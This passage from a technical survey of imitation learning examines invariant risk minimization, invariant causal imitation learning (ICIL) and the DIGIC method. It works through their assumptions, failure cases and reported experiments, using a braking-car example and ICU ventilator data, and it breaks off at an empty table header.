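The gain is large, but the 66.9% comes from a network chosen partly by its test accuracy. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues picked the IRM network from many candidate settings by its worst accuracy over all three environments, including the test environment. An engineer who has recordings from two cars and none yet from a third cannot do that. When Kamath and colleagues drew the settings at random, IRMv1 still usually beat pooled training in the test environment. But when they picked the network by its training objective, as the engineer would have to, it did notably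 worse there than a model that always outputs zero.

### Putting the imitation loss in

The objective does not depend on what the target is, so adapting it to cloning only requires replacing the prediction error in environment $e$ with the cloning loss, averaged over the moments recorded in that environment. The equally weighted sum of these losses over the environments is the pooled cloning objective, and the penalty is again the squared gradient with respect to a multiplier on the policy's output. For a yes-or-no action such as braking, that output is a score that the policy converts into a probability of braking.

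For the pooled policy at twenty metres, the gradient that the penalty measures is −0.20 in the car with the good light, where the light is more reliable than the policy's probabilities imply, and +0.20 in the car with the loose contact, where it is less reliable. A policy that uses only the gap has the right probabilities and a gradient of zero in both cars. Bica and colleagues compare their method with cloning methods that include this penalty, and the next section covers that comparison.

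Arjovsky and colleagues argue that pooled training has a good chance of working when people produced the labels from the inputs, because people tend to use the same labeling rule everywhere. Recorded actions look like such labels. If the observation contained everything the driver used and nothing that the driver's own actions had produced, the probability of braking given the whole observation would not vary between cars, and pooled cloning with enough varied data would learn it without an invariance method. The brake light breaks this condition because it is an effect of braking. Pooled cloning can also fail when data is limited, because a network that cannot determine the full rule tends to rely on whichever clue is simplest.

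IRM assumes that the examples within an environment are independent draws from one distribution, but demonstrations are sequences. In driving demonstrations, consecutive frames are nearly identical, so an hour of recording contains far less information than the same number of independent frames would. This makes it harder for the penalty to detect small differences between environments. The objective also scores only the states that the expert visited, so it does nothing to stop an invariant policy from drifting away from them.

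The penalty also does not fix the copycat problem if the previous action predicts the next one equally well in every car. Comparing more cars exposes this shortcut only if the cars differ in how long people hold the brake. If each car had a driver with a different temperament, the penalty would push the policy away from the gap, the one feature it should keep.

### When the penalty chooses the wrong predictor

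Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 can fail even with unlimited data. They reduce Colored MNIST to two binary features, shape and color. Shape disagrees with the label with probability $\alpha$ in every environment, while color disagrees with a probability that depends on the environment. With the original error rates (25% for shape, 10% and 20% for color), the full objective and IRMv1 with a very large $\lambda$ both produce a predictor that uses only shape.

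Now let the shape be wrong only 10% of the time, and the color 20% and 25%. This should be easier, since the shape is the better clue throughout. The losses, as half the mean squared error, are:

| Environment | Pooled training | IRM, full objective | IRMv1, very large $\lambda$ | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, color wrong 20% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Training, color wrong 25% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
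| Test, color wrong 90% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.5 |

IRMv1 relies on color more than pooled training does, and the reliance grows as $\lambda$ increases. This happens because the dummy multiplier requires only that no rescaling helps, whereas the full objective requires that no other last layer of any form helps. In this problem, two extra predictors that use color also meet the weaker requirement, and one of them has the lowest training error of all that do. Adding more training environments in which the color is wrong less than 28% of the time does not change this.

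In experiments with real networks, the damage was milder. IRMv1 and pooled training did about equally badly, though IRMv1 looked worse when the network processed shape and color separately. On two versions of Colored MNIST, *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports test risks of 1.44 and 0.73 for pooled training, 0.69 and 0.47 at best for IRMv1, and 0.64 and 0.29 for its own variant, MRI-v1. A classifier that always gives even odds has a risk of 0.69, so on the first version IRMv1 had stopped using the misleading clue but had not learned to use the good one.

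With finite data, sampling noise keeps any useful predictor from being exactly invariant across two recordings, so strictly enforcing the full objective's constraint leaves only the predictor that ignores its input. Kamath and colleagues show this with three environments whose error rates are off by half a percentage point or less. The constraint therefore has to be soft, and they know of no principled way to set $\lambda$.

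They also show that finding the right invariances does not determine which predictor is best. In one construction, two features each have a stable relation to the target. IRM uses the one with the lower training error, but its loss in the worst new environment approaches 0.50, no better than always predicting zero, while the other feature's loss stays at 0.47. The difference is small, but it means that a policy can satisfy conditional invariance in every environment and still be the wrong choice.

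### How many environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) examines how many environments IRM needs. In its model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, while the mean of $d_e$ others, given the label, changes with the environment. All the features are Gaussian. The learner sees a mixture of them and has unlimited data from each of $E$ environments.

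If the mixing is linear and $E$ is greater than $d_e$, every non-trivial solution that satisfies the constraint ignores the changing features. If $E$ is $d_e$ or fewer, and the environments' averages are linearly independent, some solution satisfies the constraint, uses the changing features and has a lower error than the invariant predictor, so minimizing the IRM objective favors it over the invariant predictor.

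Too few training environments can make a non-causal predictor look invariant. For example, a dashboard may have ten warning lights, each of which tracks the brake more or less well depending on the car. A weighted combination of the lights that is equally reliable in every recorded car must satisfy one equation per car, and there are ten weights to choose. With ten cars or fewer, such a combination exists and cannot be distinguished from a cause using the recordings, but it may well fail in a new car.

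Arjovsky and colleagues' own linear theorem requires more than $d-r+d/r$ sufficiently different environments, where $d$ is the dimension of the observation and $r$ that of the representation's output. With 10 invariant features and 90 changing ones, it requires more than 100 environments, while Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition requires 91. Arjovsky and colleagues considered their theorem pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. Colored MNIST, however, has a single spurious feature, so two environments already exceed the number of spurious features.

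The result for nonlinear mixing is harsher. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves like the invariant one close to the training environments and like the pooled one everywhere else. Both its IRMv1 penalty and the share of training data on which it deviates from the invariant predictor shrink exponentially as the number of changing features grows, so detecting it would take an enormous sample. In a test environment far enough from all the training ones, where the correlations have reversed, it is wrong more than 97% of the time. The proof shows that such a predictor exists and that the objective doesn't exclude it, but not that training a network would produce it. Even so, a low penalty in the recorded cars is not guaranteed to be informative about a very different car.

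Kamath and colleagues show that fewer environments can be enough under other conditions. If observations and actions take finitely many values, and the environments' probabilities are an analytic function of an underlying setting (smooth enough that a short stretch of the function determines the rest), then almost any two environments are enough to identify all the invariances that the full objective can use. For continuous observations, their result requires a whole range of environments. If the probabilities vary continuously but not analytically, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough.

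### How different they must be

Having many training environments does not help if they are alike. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) measures the diversity of environments by $\gamma$, the amount by which the average of the spurious features, given the invariant ones, changes between environments. When $\gamma$ is zero, the invariant features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. When $\gamma$ is positive and some further conditions hold, the sample size at which recovery becomes possible is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, so doubling $\gamma$ cuts the data needed to a quarter.

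They conclude that a few diverse environments can be worth more than many similar ones. But one of their other conditions is that the environments differ along every spurious direction, and the differences between $E$ environments span at most $E-1$ directions. So the old requirement of more environments than spurious directions still applies in this linear setting.

For their main result, Zhou and colleagues build problems with only two environments and a single invariant direction. An exhaustive search finds that direction from a moderate amount of data, but any fast algorithm that found it would also solve a problem they assume to be computationally hard, which is to discover which few of many variables jointly predict a target. This assumption resembles well-studied conjectures, but they do not derive it from those conjectures, and the result concerns the worst case.

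Despite what the title suggests, the difficult part is finding the predictive variables at all, and pooled cloning would struggle with that too. The spurious feature in the paper's construction is one extra column that a simple comparison of correlations across environments exposes. Still, if the assumption is right, the result rules out a general method that is always both fast and successful whenever the data suffice. The slow exhaustive search over subsets in invariant causal prediction may therefore be hard to avoid.

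Recent arguments for invariance again concern measured variables rather than learned representations. In *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove that a base environment and two sufficiently different others are enough to identify the entire causal graph, for any number of variables and arbitrarily nonlinear equations. Their method takes the difference between environments in the gradient of the log-probability of the data. The part of the gradient that depends only on the unchanging equations cancels, and an independence test on the remainder identifies which variables come last in the causal order. Once the graph is known, the imitation policy can condition on the causes of the action.

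The proof assumes that there are no hidden common causes or causal loops, and that the observed variables determine every noise term exactly. All the noise terms must also shift between environments, including the one for the expert's action, which Peters and colleagues required to stay the same. Montagna and Locatello have tested the method on synthetic data. In the braking scene, the method would need the driver's lapses to be more common in some cars than in others. It would also need the pressure on the pedal instead of a record of whether the driver braked, because many different lapses lead to the same yes or no.

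## Invariant causal imitation learning

Invariant risk minimization ignores the order of steps in a demonstration. Bica and colleagues designed invariant causal imitation learning (ICIL) specifically for demonstrations. It uses only fixed recordings from several environments to learn a policy for unrecorded environments. They know of no earlier method that attempted this.

### What the environments may change

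ICIL assumes that every observation mixes two parts. The state $s$ contains the causes of the expert's action, and $\eta^e$ contains everything else that the agent observes in environment $e$. Bica and colleagues call $\eta^e$ noise, but it need not be random, and it includes spurious features such as the dashboard light. An unknown function $q$ combines the two:

$$x^e = q(s,\eta^e).$$

For a camera in a car, $q$ turns the traffic and the dashboard into pixels. It must be invertible, meaning two different combinations of state and noise never produce the same observation. The expert's action depends only on $s$.

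Environments may differ only by interventions on the noise, and at least two recorded environments must differ in this way. The state must satisfy marginal and conditional invariance, meaning that $p(s)$ and $p(a\mid s)$ are the same in every environment. For example, a second car may have an unreliable light, but it may not drive in heavier traffic because that would change $p(s)$.

The state transition probabilities $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ must also be the same in every environment. Only those of the noise, $p^e(\eta_{t+1}\mid\eta_t,a_t)$, may vary. Bica and colleagues say ICIL handles "dynamics mismatch", by which they mean only changes in the noise dynamics. ICIL can cope with a light that lingers after braking, but it does not account for a wet road. The gap is part of the state, and a wet road changes how it evolves.

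Each observation must also contain all the causes of the action at that moment, and the observation and action together must contain everything that influences the next observation. A single camera frame fails the first requirement if the driver also reacts to the speed of the car ahead. Finally, ICIL assumes no hidden confounders, a condition that realistic systems rarely satisfy, according to *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026).

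Under these assumptions, the expert's rule written in terms of $s$ is correct in every environment. Bica and colleagues want to minimize the largest imitation error over all environments, including those without recordings. Nobody can compute that error, so ICIL minimizes other losses that should lead to the same policy. Bica and colleagues do not prove a bound on the error in a new environment. Lu, Hernández Lobato and Schoelkopf propose a related framework in *Invariant Causal Representation Learning for Generalization in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*. They claim theoretical guarantees that, if the environments change in certain mild ways, the framework identifies the right features and the result generalizes.

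### Five losses

ICIL trains one encoder $\phi$, shared by all environments, to extract the state from an observation, and a separate encoder $\mu^e$ for each environment to extract the noise. The encoders are neural networks trained with five losses.

The invariance loss is meant to make the state look alike in all environments. A classifier $c$ learns to predict from $\phi(x)$ which environment an observation came from, while the encoder learns to make this impossible by minimizing

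$$\mathcal{L}_{inv}=-\sum_e \mathbb{E}\big[H\big(c(\phi(x^e))\big)\big].$$

$H$ is the entropy of the classifier's output, which is highest when the classifier gives every environment the same probability. Suppose the light is on more often in one car than in the other. If the encoder's output includes the light, the classifier can use it to tell the cars apart and the entropy falls, so the loss pushes the encoder to leave the light out.

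The prediction loss keeps the encoders from throwing away information about what happens next. One network, $g_s$, predicts the next state. Another, $g^e_\eta$, predicts the next noise in environment $e$, and a decoder $\psi$ turns the two predictions into a predicted observation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{dyn}=\sum_e \mathbb{E}\,\big\|x^e_{t+1}-\psi\big(g_s(s_t,a_t),\,g^e_\eta(\eta^e_t,a_t)\big)\big\|^2.$$

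This loss does not determine what information each encoder keeps. If $\phi$ output the same value for every observation and the noise encoders kept all the information, the classifier could do no better than chance and the predictions could still be perfect.

A third loss reduces the mutual information between the state and the noise, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. To estimate it, an additional network $T$ receives pairs $(s,\eta)$ from the same moment and pairs shuffled across moments. The estimate is the largest value that $T$ can reach for

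$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T(s,\eta)]-\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T(s,\eta)}\big].$$

If state and noise are independent, real pairs look like shuffled ones and the estimate is zero. But ICIL's causal model does not imply independence, because the last action influences both the next state and the next noise. When the driver brakes, the gap stops shrinking and the light comes on, so the gap and the light are related. To satisfy this loss, the encoders have to divide the observation differently, for example by keeping in $\eta$ only the part of the light that the gap does not predict.

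The cloning loss is the usual one, with the extracted state in place of the observation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi}=-\sum_e \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi\big(a_t\mid\phi(x^e_t)\big)\big].$$

Only this loss gives $\phi$ a reason to keep the causes of the action.

The last loss is meant to stop the policy from drifting into states that the expert never visited. Before the main training, Bica and colleagues fit an energy-based model to the expert's observations. This model assigns each observation an energy $E(x)$ and treats its probability as proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$, so common observations have low energy. Fitting it lowers the energy of recorded observations and raises the energy of artificial ones, which a sampler produces by moving points step by step toward low energy with random noise. During the main training, the policy picks an action for a recorded observation, and the networks $g_s$, $g^e_\eta$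 and $\psi$ predict what the agent would observe next. The loss is the energy of that prediction, so it is higher for actions that would lead to unfamiliar observations.

The energy loss covers only one step from a recorded observation, so it does not train the policy to recover from several mistakes in a row. It also favors the most typical next observation over the rest of the expert's range. If an emergency calls for hard braking and that leads to a rare situation, the energy loss works against the cloning loss.

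The published algorithm sums the losses without weighting them. In each update, it uses the first four losses to adjust the state encoder, and the cloning and energy losses to adjust the policy. It then updates the classifier and the network $T$ separately. Training takes 10,000 updates on batches of 64 recorded moments.

At deployment, ICIL uses only the state encoder $\phi$ and the policy $\pi$, and it samples actions in a new environment from $\pi(\cdot\mid\phi(x))$. The classifier, decoder, energy model and transition networks are used only in training, as are the noise encoders, which are specific to the training environments. The agent therefore does not need to know which environment it is in, but its performance depends on $\phi$ extracting the right state from observations unlike any in training.

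### Copies of the state

Bica and colleagues tested ICIL on three simple control tasks: CartPole, Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum) and LunarLander. The experts were trained reinforcement learning agents that acted on the original variables. Bica and colleagues then added spurious features to the recordings. In CartPole, for example, they added a variable that identified the environment and copies of the cart's velocity, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity. They multiplied the copies by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other, and by a random number between −1 and 1 in the test environment. A policy that balances the pole using the copied angle can push the cart the wrong way when the multiplier is negative.

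Each method learned from 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 trajectories per training environment. Bica and colleagues repeated every experiment 10 times with new demonstrations and new multipliers, ran each policy for 300 episodes, and scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1. ICIL consistently did better than the alternatives. These were plain cloning and three other methods that need only recordings:

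- RCAL, which adds a penalty on the rewards that the cloned policy implies
- ValueDICE, which tries to match the expert's distribution of states and actions
- EDM, which learns the policy together with an energy model of its states

For BeamRider, an Atari shooting game, Bica and colleagues rotated every frame 10 degrees left in one training environment and 10 degrees right in the other, and left the test frames unrotated. ICIL again did best. But the test angle lies between the two training angles, so this is a milder test than using a multiplier with the wrong sign.

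In further experiments on CartPole, Bica and colleagues removed the losses one at a time and found that each contributed to the score in the test environment, the invariance loss by far the most. They also found that plain cloning failed to generalize beyond its training environments. When they raised the number of added variables from 3 to 12, with five trajectories per environment, ICIL's score held up while those of plain cloning and EDM dropped.

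Bica and colleagues also added the IRM penalty from the previous section to each of the four alternatives. This generally did not help and made training less stable. The penalty may have been too weak to help, but they do not report its weight.

There is a more basic reason in the control tasks. The copies contain nothing about the expert's action that the originals do not already contain, so the distribution of the action given the whole observation is the same in both training environments. Conditional invariance therefore holds even if a policy's features include the copies, and a penalty for violating it has no reason to remove them. The invariance loss does have one, because a copy with twice the spread, or a variable that identifies the environment, makes the environments easy to tell apart. In these tasks, then, marginal invariance provides information that conditional invariance does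 not. (With unlimited recordings, pooled cloning would find nothing useful in the copies either, but many different networks fit two multipliers equally well and disagree at a third.)

### Ventilators in intensive care

The medical test used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients. Each hour, the policy decided whether to put a patient on a mechanical ventilator. It received 52 measurements, such as heart rate and oxygen saturation, from each of the last four hours. Bica and colleagues built two training environments and one test environment, each with 2,000 patients. They added 20 artificial variables that equaled the clinician's action with probability 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.8 in the test environment. They compare these variables to selection bias in real hospitals, where patients with an irrelevant second illness may happen to receive a treatment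 more often.

The table shows how well each policy agreed with the clinicians in the test environment. AUC is the probability that the policy gives a higher score to a random moment when the clinician chose the ventilator than to a random moment when the clinician did not.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy with IRM penalty | AUC | AUC with IRM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 78.3% | 79.1% | 0.762 | 0.767 |
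| RCAL | 79.0% | 78.9% | 0.771 | 0.766 |
| ValueDICE | 79.4% | 76.6% | 0.784 | 0.730 |
| EDM | 78.6% | 78.1% | 0.741 | 0.717 |
| ICIL | 85.5% | – | 0.856 | – |

ICIL disagreed with the clinicians in 14.5% of cases, about a third less often than plain cloning, which disagreed in 21.7%. The standard deviations over 10 runs were at most 0.3 percentage points for both, so chance does not explain the difference. The IRM penalty raised the accuracy of plain cloning by less than a percentage point and lowered the accuracy of the other three methods.

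It is less clear that the added variables explain the difference. If they are binary, like the action, one that equals the action 10% of the time is its opposite 90% of the time. A policy that always did the opposite of one such variable would agree with the clinicians in 80% to 90% of the training moments but only 20% of the test moments. Plain cloning agreed in 78% of the test moments, so it cannot have relied on the variables in that way. Bica and colleagues do not report cloning's accuracy without the added variables, so we cannot tell how much the variables harmed it.

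The test also measures agreement with clinicians, not patient outcomes. A policy can agree with clinicians more often and still make mistakes where they matter most. Bica and colleagues note that ICIL would copy an expert's flaws. Because the data are fixed recordings, the policy's decisions never affect a patient's next measurements, so the drift that the energy loss is meant to prevent cannot occur in this test.

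### Two hospitals

Bica and colleagues want a policy that works for "a hospital, region, or patient demographic" that has no training data. But hospitals differ in how ill their patients are, and ICIL assumes that the state has the same distribution in every environment. The experiments never test what happens when this assumption fails. The control tasks use the same game in every environment, and all the intensive care patients come from one database.

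Suppose that 20% of patients at hospital A and 60% at hospital B are severely ill, and that clinicians at both follow the same rule, which depends only on severity. Severity is then the only cause of the action, and its effect on the action is the same at both hospitals. Behavioral cloning on the pooled records would learn this rule, which would also work at a third hospital where clinicians follow it.

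ICIL's classifier, though, can use severity to distinguish the hospitals. If it assigns severe patients to B and all others to A, it correctly classifies 60% of B's patients and 80% of A's, or 70% overall. The invariance loss therefore pushes the encoder to remove information about severity, just as it would for a dashboard light.

Whether the encoder drops severity depends on how much severity helps predict the action. If the encoder hides severity, the classifier's entropy is $\ln 2 = 0.693$, the maximum for two hospitals. If the encoder keeps it, the best classifier gives a severe patient a 75% chance of coming from B and any other patient a 33% chance, and its average entropy is 0.607. Keeping severity therefore adds 0.086 to the invariance loss. The table shows how much it lowers the cloning loss under two possible rules.

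| What clinicians do at both hospitals | Cloning loss with severity | Cloning loss without severity | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilate every severe patient and nobody else | 0 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| Ventilate 70% of severe patients and 30% of the others | 0.611 | 0.690 | 0.079 |

If clinicians ventilate all the severe patients and no others, keeping severity lowers the imitation loss by far more than it raises the invariance loss, so the encoder keeps it. If they ventilate 70% of severe patients and 30% of the others, keeping severity lowers the imitation loss by 0.079 but raises the invariance loss by 0.086. The combined loss is then lowest when the encoder removes severity completely, and the policy ventilates every patient with a probability of 46%, regardless of severity.

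This calculation assumes an optimal classifier and equal loss weights, as in the published algorithm. If the invariance loss had about eight times the weight, hiding severity would score better than keeping it, even under the stricter rule. The prediction and mutual information losses do not prevent this, because the noise encoders can store severity and the decoder can still predict the next observation.

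The same conflict arises with other numbers. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, any policy that acts on them ventilates the same share of patients at both. Suppose clinicians ventilate 20% of patients at A and 60% at B. The policy's disagreement rates at the two hospitals then add up to at least 40 percentage points, whatever share it ventilates.

Research on domain adaptation, which transfers a classifier from labeled data in one setting to another setting, has general versions of this argument. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a lower bound on the sum of the error rates $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ in the two settings:

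$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(\text{labels})-d_{JS}(\text{features})\big)^2,$$

where $d_{JS}$ measures how far apart the two settings are in the distribution of the labels or of the features. When the labels differ more than the features do, making the features more alike raises the bound. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods that learn invariant features while minimizing the error in the first setting are "fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ". According to *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024), when label rates differ, no transformation can equalize both the distribution of the features and their distribution given the label.

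In ICIL's defense, its assumptions exclude the two hospitals. They also imply that experts take each action equally often in every environment, which an engineer can check before training. If clinicians at one recorded hospital ventilate patients three times as often as clinicians at another, ICIL, or at least its invariance loss, is the wrong choice. Equal rates do not prove that the assumptions hold, since a difference in one cause can cancel a difference in another.

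The classifier can also overlook a spurious feature. Consider one of the variables added to the intensive care data, again as a yes-or-no variable, and suppose that clinicians ventilate in half of all moments. Whether the variable equals the action 10% or 20% of the time, it is then "yes" in exactly half of the moments, so by itself it reveals nothing about which environment a record came from. Yet its opposite predicts the action correctly 80% to 90% of the time. Only a test of conditional invariance would detect it directly, since the chance of ventilation given the variable changes between environments. (The classifier could still detect it together with severity, because the two would disagree more often in one environment than in the other.)

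A conditional test could replace the classifier, checking only whether the environment helps predict the action once the features are known. This test would keep severity as a feature in the two hospitals, but it would also keep the copies in CartPole. An engineer has to decide in advance whether differences in how common a feature is indicate a spurious feature or a different population, and the recordings alone may not contain enough information to tell.

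### Reruns and criticism

Later researchers have reused parts of ICIL more often than they have repeated the whole experiment. Jabri, Papadakis and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Representation Learning for Generalizable Imitation*, tested the idea behind the invariance loss inside GAIL, which, unlike ICIL, trains by interacting with the environment. They used three simulated robot tasks and BeamRider with randomly rotated frames. In the robot tasks, they made scrambled copies of the last three variables by multiplying them by a different random matrix in each environment. They also added random noise to the originals, so that a policy would be more likely to rely on the copies than in Bica and colleagues' tasks. Demonstrations came from five environments and the tests from five others.

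Jabri and colleagues' own method does not need environment labels. Like ICIL, it splits each observation into state and noise. It then looks for the small change to the noise that most alters the extracted state, rebuilds the observation with that change, and trains the encoder to extract the same state from both versions. This did better in the unseen environments than the version of GAIL with an environment classifier, even though the classifier had the environment labels. The method never compares how common features are in different environments, so a difference in severity between hospitals would not by itself be a reason to discard severity. Jabri and colleagues acknowledge that they, too, assume the causal features are invariant across environments.

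A less favorable result comes from reinforcement learning. In *Generalizing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Variational Causal Reasoning*, Ding, Lin and colleagues (2022) used ICIL's feature learning to build a transition model and planned actions with it. In one task, an agent has to fetch a key and open a door. During training, the key and the door were always in the same row. When the test kept this pattern, the ICIL variant scored 67.1 and GRADER, their own method, which estimates an explicit causal graph, scored 64.2. When the test placed the key and the door independently, the ICIL variant fell to 15.9 and GRADER to 61.4, while PETS, a planner with no causal component, scored 20.6. In a task simulating collisions between cars and pedestrians, the scores after a similar change were 21.7 for the ICIL variant, 84.3 for GRADER and 44.6 for PETS.

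These numbers are weak evidence of how well ICIL imitates, because Ding and colleagues used it only to predict transitions and had no demonstrations. They also broke a pattern that was present in all the training tasks, and comparing environments can only reveal patterns that differ between them.

In *DIGIC*, Chen, Liang and Lin (2024) turn this last point into a general criticism. ICIL's assumptions require an intervention on at least one part of the noise, but not necessarily on every part. The assumptions can therefore hold when a chime sounds at short gaps in every car and the driver ignores it, but ICIL cannot detect that the chime is spurious. Chen, Liang and Lin call such methods non-causal because they find what is stable rather than what the expert responds to.

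To test the criticism, they built control tasks as Bica and colleagues had, but added an extra spurious feature that did not vary between the training environments. Cloning with the IRM penalty then generalized no better than plain cloning. They did not run ICIL, although its classifier would have given no more incentive than the IRM penalty to remove a feature that is the same in every training environment.

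## Finding the causes of an action from one environment

Cases like the chime, which sounds at short gaps in every car, lead Chen, Liang and Lin to conclude that variation between environments is not sufficient for finding the causes of an action. They argue that it is not necessary either. Their framework, DIGIC, looks for the causes in demonstrations from a single environment and then clones the expert's behavior using only those causes.

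### A spurious feature that never varies

Their example has three features. $X_3$ causes the action $A$, and $X_1$ depends on $X_3$ but does not influence the action. The only difference between the two environments is the value of $X_2$, which is fixed within each one. In both, $X_1$ and the action are related only through $X_3$.

In the car, $X_3$ could be the gap, $X_1$ the chime and $X_2$ the color of the dashboard, blue in one car and red in the other. Suppose that half of all gaps are short, and that the chime sounds at 90% of short gaps and 10% of long ones. The driver brakes at 80% of short gaps and 10% of long ones. The chance of braking, in either car, is then:

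| | Chime sounds | Chime silent |
|---|---|---|
| All gaps together | 73% | 17% |
| Short gaps | 80% | 80% |
| Long gaps | 10% | 10% |

Comparing the cars rules out only the color as a cause of braking. The chime sounds half the time in both cars and predicts braking equally well in both, so it is marginally and conditionally invariant, and a method that keeps all invariant features will keep it.

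The last two rows of the table, which come from only one car, show that the chime does not cause braking. Once we know the gap, the chime gives no further information about braking, which statisticians write as $A \perp X_1 \mid X_3$. But the gap still gives information about braking once we know whether the chime sounds. DIGIC uses this asymmetry to identify the causes of an action. The causes stay related to the action no matter which other variables we hold fixed, and the other variables give no further information about the action once we hold the causes fixed.

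With enough recordings of short gaps where the chime stays silent, plain cloning would learn to ignore the chime, just as it would learn to ignore the copies in CartPole. A policy that never receives the chime as an input does not need such recordings.

### From correlations to a mask

Recordings alone generally do not determine the direction of every causal arrow, so DIGIC looks for a simpler structure, the moral graph. The moral graph is the causal graph with a link added between any two variables that cause the same effect, and then the directions of all arrows removed.

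For linear equations, the moral graph leaves a trace in the covariance matrix, which lists how strongly each pair of variables varies together. Loh and Bühlmann (2013), in *High-dimensional learning of linear causal networks via inverse covariance estimation*, prove that if two variables have no link in the moral graph, their entry in the inverse of this matrix is zero. Suppose that the urgency of the traffic has variance 1, and that the loudness of the chime and the pressure on the pedal each equal the urgency plus separate noise, also with variance 1. In the order urgency, chime, pedal, the matrix and its inverse are

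$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&2&1\\1&1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1&-1\\-1&1&0\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The chime and the pedal have a covariance of 1, but their entry in the inverse covariance matrix is 0 because they are related only through the urgency. The entry for the urgency and the pedal is −1, which indicates a direct link.

*Structure estimation for discrete graphical models* (2012) proves a similar result for discrete variables, such as yes-or-no ones, but only for graphs of certain shapes and, in general, only after adding further variables to the matrix. DIGIC tries to extend the idea to any distribution by having a neural network construct the additional variables from the observation and the action. It computes the covariance matrix of all these variables over a batch of recordings and uses the inverse to identify which observed variables are linked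 to the action. A mask sets the others to zero, and a policy learns from the rest by behavioral cloning. The mask stays fixed after training.

The network and the policy train together on the cloning loss, which rewards good predictions of the expert's action but does not directly reward an inverse matrix that matches the causal structure. Chen, Liang and Lin prove their guarantee for an ideal discovery step, not for this network.

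### Why neighbors can count as causes

In a moral graph, the neighbors of the action are its causes, its effects and any other causes of those effects. These neighbors are the same as the causes only if no observed variable is an effect of the action. Chen, Liang and Lin justify this condition by noting that the expert observes before acting. Chen and colleagues, who developed Causal-ACT, also draw a causal graph in which the action affects only the next observation.

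Whether the condition holds depends on how the recorder pairs observations with actions. If it saves each frame a moment after the driver's foot moves, the brake light is an effect of the action and DIGIC will keep it. If the dashboard also warns of a blown fuse that disables the light, the warning becomes a neighbor of the action too, because the fuse and the brake both affect the light.

With correct timing, the light in the current frame reflects the previous action. If the driver's lapses of attention last several frames, the light helps predict the next action even when the gap is known, so DIGIC would still keep it. DIGIC could drop the light only if the lapses were independent from one frame to the next. It is therefore poorly suited to the copycat problem, in which the previous action helps predict the next one even given everything else in the observation.

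### What the theorem guarantees

Chen, Liang and Lin define success by outcomes. In every possible environment, the outcome of interest, such as whether the car stops in time, must have the same distribution under the cloned policy as under the expert's. Their Theorem 1 states that, with unlimited data, cloning from the causes of the action produces such a policy under these conditions:

- Every new environment results from an intervention on observed variables that spares the action and the outcome.
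- The causes take no values in the new environment that they never took in the recorded one.
- The features given to the policy really are the causes of the expert's action.

The intervention does not change how the expert decides, so the recorded relation between the causes and the action still holds. The policy has learned this relation for every value of the causes that will occur. It therefore acts as the expert would, and its outcomes have the same distribution as the expert's.

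ICIL requires the causes to have the same distribution in every environment, but Theorem 1 only requires that the recordings cover the range of values, so the new city may have heavier traffic, and the second hospital may have three times as many severely ill patients. The policy also doesn't need recordings of every combination of causes and spurious features, as it would under the coverage condition of Spencer and colleagues. A wet road is still a problem because it changes how braking affects the stopping distance, and therefore changes the equation for the outcome.

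### Faithfulness

Theorem 1 assumes the causes are known, and finding them from recordings requires another assumption, called faithfulness. The Markov condition states that variables separated in the causal graph are independent in the data. Faithfulness is the converse, that every independence in the data, conditional or not, follows from the graph. Without it, a lack of correlation between a variable and the action would not be evidence that the variable isn't a cause.

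Faithfulness fails when influences cancel. For example, rain may make a driver brake sooner but also drive more slowly, which reduces the need to brake. If the two effects balanced exactly, rain would be statistically independent of braking even though it influences braking.

Chen, Liang and Lin defend the faithfulness assumption by arguing that the set of unfaithful models has measure zero, so a model with randomly chosen coefficients would almost never be unfaithful. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) calls this perhaps the most powerful and common defense, but argues that reliable discovery from finite data requires something close to a stronger assumption, which also rules out dependences too close to zero. Near-cancellations can violate this stronger assumption, and they are not rare. In simulations, *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal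 inference* (2012), which DIGIC cites for the measure-zero claim, finds that the volume of models violating the stronger assumption grows significantly with the number of cycles in the graph (ignoring the direction of the arrows).

Some systems produce such violations systematically. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) describes systems in which two variables have a correlation above 0.95 but are connected only through a chain of direct causal links, each with a correlation indistinguishable from zero. A skilled driver may create a similar pattern by keeping a steady distance from the car ahead. The less the gap varies, the less evidence the recordings may contain that the driver is responding to it.

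### Six control tasks

Chen, Liang and Lin tested DIGIC on six simulated control tasks, using training recordings from one environment. Following Bica and colleagues, they added an environment identifier and scaled copies of some state variables, and they changed the scale in the test environment. They ran 100 episodes per evaluation and repeated each experiment 10 times. DIGIC performed nearly as well as the expert on most tasks in the training environment. In the test environment, it generally earned more reward than both plain cloning and the method of de Haan and colleagues. That method did better than plain cloning overall but failed on some tasks.

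The paper also reports how many of the added variables DIGIC recognized as spurious:

| Task | Scaled copies recognized | Environment identifier recognized |
|---|---|---|
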